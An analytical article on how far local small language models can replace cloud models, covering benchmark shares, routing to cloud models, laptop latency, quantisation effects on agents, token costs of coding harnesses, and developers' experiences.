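Local models can take over most short, self-contained requests and many small, well-defined coding jobs. On four large sets of questions, two 2025 models that fit on a gaming card averaged 67% and 70%, against 79% for GPT-5. But short requests make up a much smaller share of the total work than of the request count. A laptop can also take minutes to start replying.

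### The argument that agents need little from a model

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for handing work to small models. It defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10B parameters.

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models suit agents because agents use only a narrow part of what a model can do. Suppose an agent handles a shop's email. For each message, the harness prompts the model to pick a category, extract the order number and fill in a reply template. These tasks need only a few skills, and the program that reads the reply accepts only one format. A small model fine-tuned on these calls could do them as well as a large one. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving a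 70B to 175B model.

The agent also produces the training data. Its owner records the calls, removes private information, groups similar calls and fine-tunes a small model for each group, which takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through screenshots and clicks. All three are open-source agents. The estimates are based on what each agent uses its model for, and the researchers did not test them by replacing any calls. They would keep a large model for work such as system design, debugging and recovery from unexpected errors, which often determines whether the whole job succeeds.

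One objection to using small models is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can make up the difference, that extra reasoning costs less on a small model, and that agents already divide the work into simple pieces. The last reply holds only if the work has been divided well, which is often the hard part.

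Another objection is that cloud companies can run large models cheaply because many customers keep the hardware busy, while a specialised small model may sit idle and still need staff to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that which option is cheaper depends on the case.

Errors on narrow calls also add up over a run. A small model that handles 30 of an agent's calls with 99% accuracy on each call gets all 30 right only 74% of the time, so without checks about a quarter of the agent's runs fail on these calls.

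### How many questions local models answer

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured the share directly by giving more than 20 local models about a million single questions. Half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, and the rest were mostly science and mathematics questions with known answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, a local model succeeded if another model judged its reply at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model.

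The table shows the share of questions that each of three models got right, and the share that at least one local model got right. GPT-OSS-120B counts as local in the study because it has under 20B active parameters, but it needs far more memory than a gaming card has.

| Questions | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | At least one local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts | 77.3% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 97.8% |
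| NaturalReasoning (science and mathematics) | 67.3% | 65.0% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 48.9% | 55.3% | 64.4% | 77.0% |
| Average | 66.7% | 72.0% | 78.9% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline claim that local models can answer 88.7% of queries corresponds to the last column. No user gets that result, because it assumes that someone always picks the right model for each question, and it counts lucky guesses as correct answers. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers per question, so if 20 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Another table in the paper gives 63.0% instead of 88.3% for NaturalReasoning, and using the lower figure would reduce the average by about six points.

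The single-model columns are more useful. GPT-OSS-20B would get about two thirds of these questions right, and Qwen3-32B averaged 70.1%. "Most" is therefore true, although GPT-5 also missed a fifth. The ChatGPT prompts are weak evidence about the gap to the frontier, since GPT-5 scored lower on them than GPT-OSS-120B. Either the prompts were too easy to separate the models or the judge couldn't tell their replies apart.

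The best local model handled 23.2% of the questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The newest models in the study date from October 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the figure for short questions is probably higher now. In Tunguz's small test, local models tied with a cloud model on 25 everyday tasks, which is consistent with a higher figure.

### Most requests are not most of the work

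The study's main results leave out long conversations and agents, which use far more computing per request. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy estimates, gives 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer and 150 for one task delegated to an agent, though the agent figure rests on a single estimate with a range of 60 to 290. At those rates, if someone makes 99 short requests and delegates one task, the short requests use about 34 watt-hours in total and the task accounts for about 80% of the energy. A local model that handled all 99 short requests would therefore do only about a fifth of the computing, measured by energy.

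Difficulty also varies within a field. On engineering questions, at least one local model succeeded on 99% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 41% of the NaturalReasoning questions. The mix of requests also affects how much work a local model can take over. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 47% of the ChatGPT prompts concerned arts, entertainment and media, where a fluent reply is often good enough.

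They also tried to weight the answers by economic value, using the share of US output that each occupation's industry produces. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89.2% of the ChatGPT prompts, and those successes covered 69.6% of output. On NaturalReasoning, even Qwen3-235B, which is too large to run locally, covered only 23.3%. Both coverage figures rest on the assumption that a correct answer does the work of the occupation, and the researchers describe them as upper bounds.

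No such weighting measures how much one answer matters. A lawyer might ask a model to reformat 19 documents and then ask whether a contract clause is enforceable. A local model could handle the 19 reformatting requests, which are 95% of the queries, but a wrong answer about the clause could cost more than the local model saved on the rest.

### Handing the hard requests to a cloud model

Routing means sending routine requests to a local model and hard ones to a cloud model. This requires deciding which requests are hard, ideally before using much computing on them.

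The simplest way to choose between a local and a cloud model is a fixed rule, such as keeping summaries local and sending legal questions to the cloud. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and combining information from long documents. A router instead chooses a model for each request. It may turn the request into an embedding and compare it with past requests, or use a small language model to write the decision. Either way, developers train or tune the router on records of how well each model did.

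In a cascade, the local model tries first, and the harness sends the request to the cloud if the answer fails a check. This works well for code with good tests, because a failing test or a repeated tool call is a clear reason to switch to the cloud. It works less well for summaries, which may read smoothly and still be wrong.

RouteLLM, a router that chooses between two models, is the best-known measured example. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that it cut costs by up to 85% while matching GPT-4's quality, and that such routers choose correctly 70 to 85% of the time. RouteLLM was tested on academic benchmarks, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the saving may not hold against today's frontier models.

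Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a service that receives 80.2 million queries a day. Four small models of 4B to 20B ran on Apple computers, and Qwen3-235B ran in a data centre. The table shows the savings relative to sending every query to the large model.

| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

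The simulation assumes that every query the router gets wrong goes to the large model, so quality never falls. A real router also makes the opposite mistake and leaves hard queries with the local model. Suppose 80% of queries are easy enough for the local model, and the router classifies both easy and hard queries correctly 80% of the time. It then correctly keeps 64% of all queries local, needlessly sends 16% to the cloud, and leaves 4% with the local model, which gets them wrong. About one in 17 local answers is wrong, and the user doesn't know which. The cost figures also use online prices for the small models and leave out the price of the user's own computer.

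Routing is harder for agents than for single questions. By the time a harness detects that the local model is stuck, the model may have damaged files, and the cloud model has to read the history before continuing. The handoff also sends that history to the cloud company, exposing data that some users chose a local model to keep private.

### Waiting for the first reply

A language model has to read its whole prompt before it writes anything, which is slow on a laptop. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, nasutton ran Qwen3.8-27B, quantized to 3 bits, on a MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory. It read about 90 tokens per second and wrote about 10. A data-centre graphics card can read more than 10,000 per second.

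Each harness attempted eight short Python exercises three times, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt and a context window of 32,768 tokens. The table shows six of the nine harnesses. Speed is the number of tokens written divided by the total time, including time spent reading and running tools.

| Harness | Opening prompt (tokens) | Wait before first reply | Window left after the prompt | Tokens written per second | Passed, of 24 |
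|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1,171 | 12 s | 96% | 8.0 | 11 |
| pi | 2,008 | 22 s | 94% | 8.1 | 19 |
| chad | 2,563 | 26 s | 92% | 7.9 | 24 |
| Codex | 7,804 | 88 s | 76% | 6.9 | 19 |
| goose | 9,617 | 110 s | 71% | 8.0 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 18,046 | 226 s | 45% | 5.7 | 15 |

The local model took almost four minutes to read OpenCode's instructions and tool descriptions, which filled more than half of its context window before it did any work. A developer using a cloud model would hardly notice the same prompt.

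On later turns the software reused 94 to 100% of its stored results, and the typical wait fell to between 1 and 10 seconds. Some harnesses send extra requests to write session titles or summaries. OpenCode sent 33 of these over the 24 attempts, nearly all while the model was working on the task.

nasutton built chad specifically for this model and this kind of computer, and warns against reading the pass counts as a ranking because the exercises are trivial. The waiting times are more reliable, since a separate program recorded them for every harness in the table.

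### How fast a computer can write

Memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes:

highest tokens per second = memory speed ÷ data read per token

Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB from memory per second. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B reads 13.5 GB per token, so it can write at most about 40 tokens per second. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reads only 1.5 GB per token, so its limit is about 360. Real speeds are lower, but the difference explains why many people with laptops choose mixture-of-experts models. Pedal Assist Coding, a programmer's blog, also describes the dense 27B model as slow, and says it does well at analysis but overthinks when writing code.

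Overthinking can make a model's responses very slow on a laptop. In Liu and Han's coding tests, Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasoned for more than 32,000 tokens in one response, which would take more than 53 minutes at 10 tokens per second.

The context of a long session also uses memory that other programs need. Closing those programs helps, but the computer then does little else while the agent works.

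Running the same model on a local computer doesn't save energy either. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, an Nvidia B200, a data-centre card, delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the M4 Max when each handled one query at a time. Handling 64 queries at once made the B200 another 11 to 20 times more efficient, a gain that a computer with one user can't match. Routing saves energy in the simulation because it sends queries to smaller models.

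### Fewer bits can stop an agent from working

Quantisation reduces accuracy only slightly on single questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each halving of precision, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Qwen3-14B at 4 bits slightly outscored Qwen3-4B at 16 bits on graduate-level questions, 49.0% to 48.5%, so the larger model is usually the better use of the same memory.

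Agents can fail more abruptly. Wang and Huang ran the 3.7B Granite 4.2 model on their 18 tasks at four levels of precision. The table gives its average score, out of 1, in two harnesses.

| Bits per parameter | Mingbird | pi |
|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 0.860 | 0.568 |
| 4.85 | 0.822 | 0.493 |
| 3.63 | 0.458 | 0.195 |
| 3.15 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

Scores changed little between 6.50 and 4.85 bits but collapsed below 4 bits, and at 3.15 bits every pi run reached its time limit. The fall from 0.822 to 0.029 suggests that the model had lost some basic ability, such as following the format of a tool call, since mistakes that add up over a task would probably cause a more gradual decline.

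Wang and Huang's results didn't support their expectation that a good harness would matter more as precision fell. At the two higher precision levels, most of pi's losses came from missing the time limit. When Wang and Huang scored the files that pi had written by then, its averages rose to about 0.855, the same as Mingbird's. At 3.15 bits, the model did poorly with either harness.

How far a model can be quantized before it breaks probably depends on its size. nasutton's 27B model ran at 3 bits and passed all 24 attempts in chad, although the exercises were easy. Agents should therefore run at 4 bits or more, unless a test on the user's own work shows that fewer are enough.

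### Tokens per solved task

Harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev compared harnesses and found pass rates within 8 points of each other. They also measured tokens per solved task, including the tokens used in failed attempts.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| goose | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

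OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as goose, although it took at most a fifth more turns.

Much of that difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's total works out to about 750 tokens per turn, but nasutton found that its opening prompt is 9,617 tokens, and a harness resends the prompt every turn. Goose's total probably leaves out most of this repeated text, while OpenCode's includes text that the server had already stored. On a home computer that reuses its stored results, repeated text takes little time to process, so a user shouldn't expect OpenCode to run 40 times slower.

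Other comparisons also find large differences in token use or cost. Vats and Golev cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 read 256.9 million tokens in one harness and 3.9 million in another, and its scores differed by 5.7 points. Wang and Huang cite a study of three lightweight coding models in which tokens per solved task varied more than 20-fold. They also cite a study of Claude Code and Codex in which the harness changed the cost by a factor of at most 2.6.

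Time per finished job is the more useful number for a local user. In Wang and Huang's tests with the 3.7B model, Mingbird needed 6 minutes of running time for each task whose files it completed, pi needed 10 and OpenCode 195. With the 4.7B model, they needed 5, 6 and 11 minutes. Failed runs account for much of the wasted time, so a harness that suits the model saves time mainly by completing more tasks.

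### What three developers found in daily use

Three developers described their experience with local models in June and July 2026, before the release of Qwen3.8-27B. They used similar models but came to different conclusions.

Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, was the most positive. Boykis ran Google's Gemma 4 26B in the pi harness on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory, and had the personal impression that local coding agents reached about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. The tasks included splitting a notebook into five or six modules, writing unit tests and starting a recommendation system from scratch. Boykis calls none of them groundbreaking, but says that local models couldn't do them six months earlier.

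Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tested some of the same models more systematically in *Experiences with local models for coding* and found them "very far away" from larger ones. The tests ran on two Macs, with 48 GB and 64 GB of memory. One task was to sort an existing bar chart and label it with running percentages. Gemma 4 26B did this when Böckeler worked with it interactively, then failed all three automated attempts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 15 minutes of back-and-forth in the interactive test, then succeeded in both automated attempts.

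Another task, a chart of visitors by country, went wrong in five of seven runs on the smaller Mac and once on the larger one, with the same settings. Böckeler couldn't explain the difference. With so few runs, much of it could be due to chance, and anyone's impression from a handful of sessions may be unreliable for the same reason.

In daily use, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was good at adding entries to a website and often adequate for scripts and small, precisely described changes. It started well when building a game from a plan written by Claude Sonnet, but failed when the logic became complicated. Böckeler now uses the local model for small tasks, often ones that a larger model has planned. A colleague, Jigar Jani, does almost all coding with the same model on a 48 GB MacBook, in a real Python and React project. Jani keeps adding instructions to the harness and says reviewing the code is essential.

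In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026), the founder of a small software company, reports running Qwen models of 27B and 35B on an RTX 6000 Pro, a professional workstation card that paid for itself in two or three months. Yet Ellis won't leave the models unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and invent things, especially when quantised to fit a consumer card. Claude and Codex still do most of Ellis's own work. Ellis also doubts that SWE-bench Verified scores (77.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and 88.6 for Claude Opus 4.8) predict much about work on distributed systems in Go, since the benchmark's tasks are all in Python.

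Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of comparison. Boykis compared local models with what they could do half a year earlier, while Böckeler compared them with the frontier models used every day at work. Jani's success suggests that effort spent on the harness and on a single project also matters. All three developers still had a person check the results.

### Reasons to accept a weaker model

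Privacy is the strongest reason to use a local model, because a model that runs on the user's own machine doesn't send documents or code to anyone. Ellis's business customers take control over their data very seriously, and some organisations may be allowed to use only a local model, even if it is weaker. The advantage lasts only while everything stays local, since web searches reveal the user's queries and routing sends the hardest requests to a cloud model.

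Whether a local model saves money depends on how the user pays for the cloud model it would replace. Ellis puts a top individual subscription at $200 a month and considers it subsidised. At the $330,000 that Ellis gives as the median salary at Uber, $200 buys about an hour and a quarter of an engineer's time, so a local model that needs even two extra hours of checking a month costs more than it saves. For companies that pay per token, the savings can be larger. According to Ellis, Uber limited spending to $1,500 a month per developer for each tool. A $4,000 computer that replaced all of the cloud use would pay for itself in 20 months against the subscription and in less than three against Uber's limit. The savings are likely to be greatest for automated jobs that process simple text all day, since they use many tokens and need little skill.

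A local model works offline, which matters to people who travel, work in secure buildings or have poor connections. Without web search, though, it depends on its training and whatever documentation is on the disk.

Independence matters because a cloud company can change its prices, limits or models at any time. Ellis gives the example of GitHub Copilot, which offered 1,500 requests for $39 a month and then began charging its customers by the token. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model or change how it behaves, so a company that has tested one for a particular job can keep using it for years.

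Böckeler also enjoyed that the weaker model made for slower work and more review. Strong models had made it tempting to stop reading the code, which often led to surprises and rework later.
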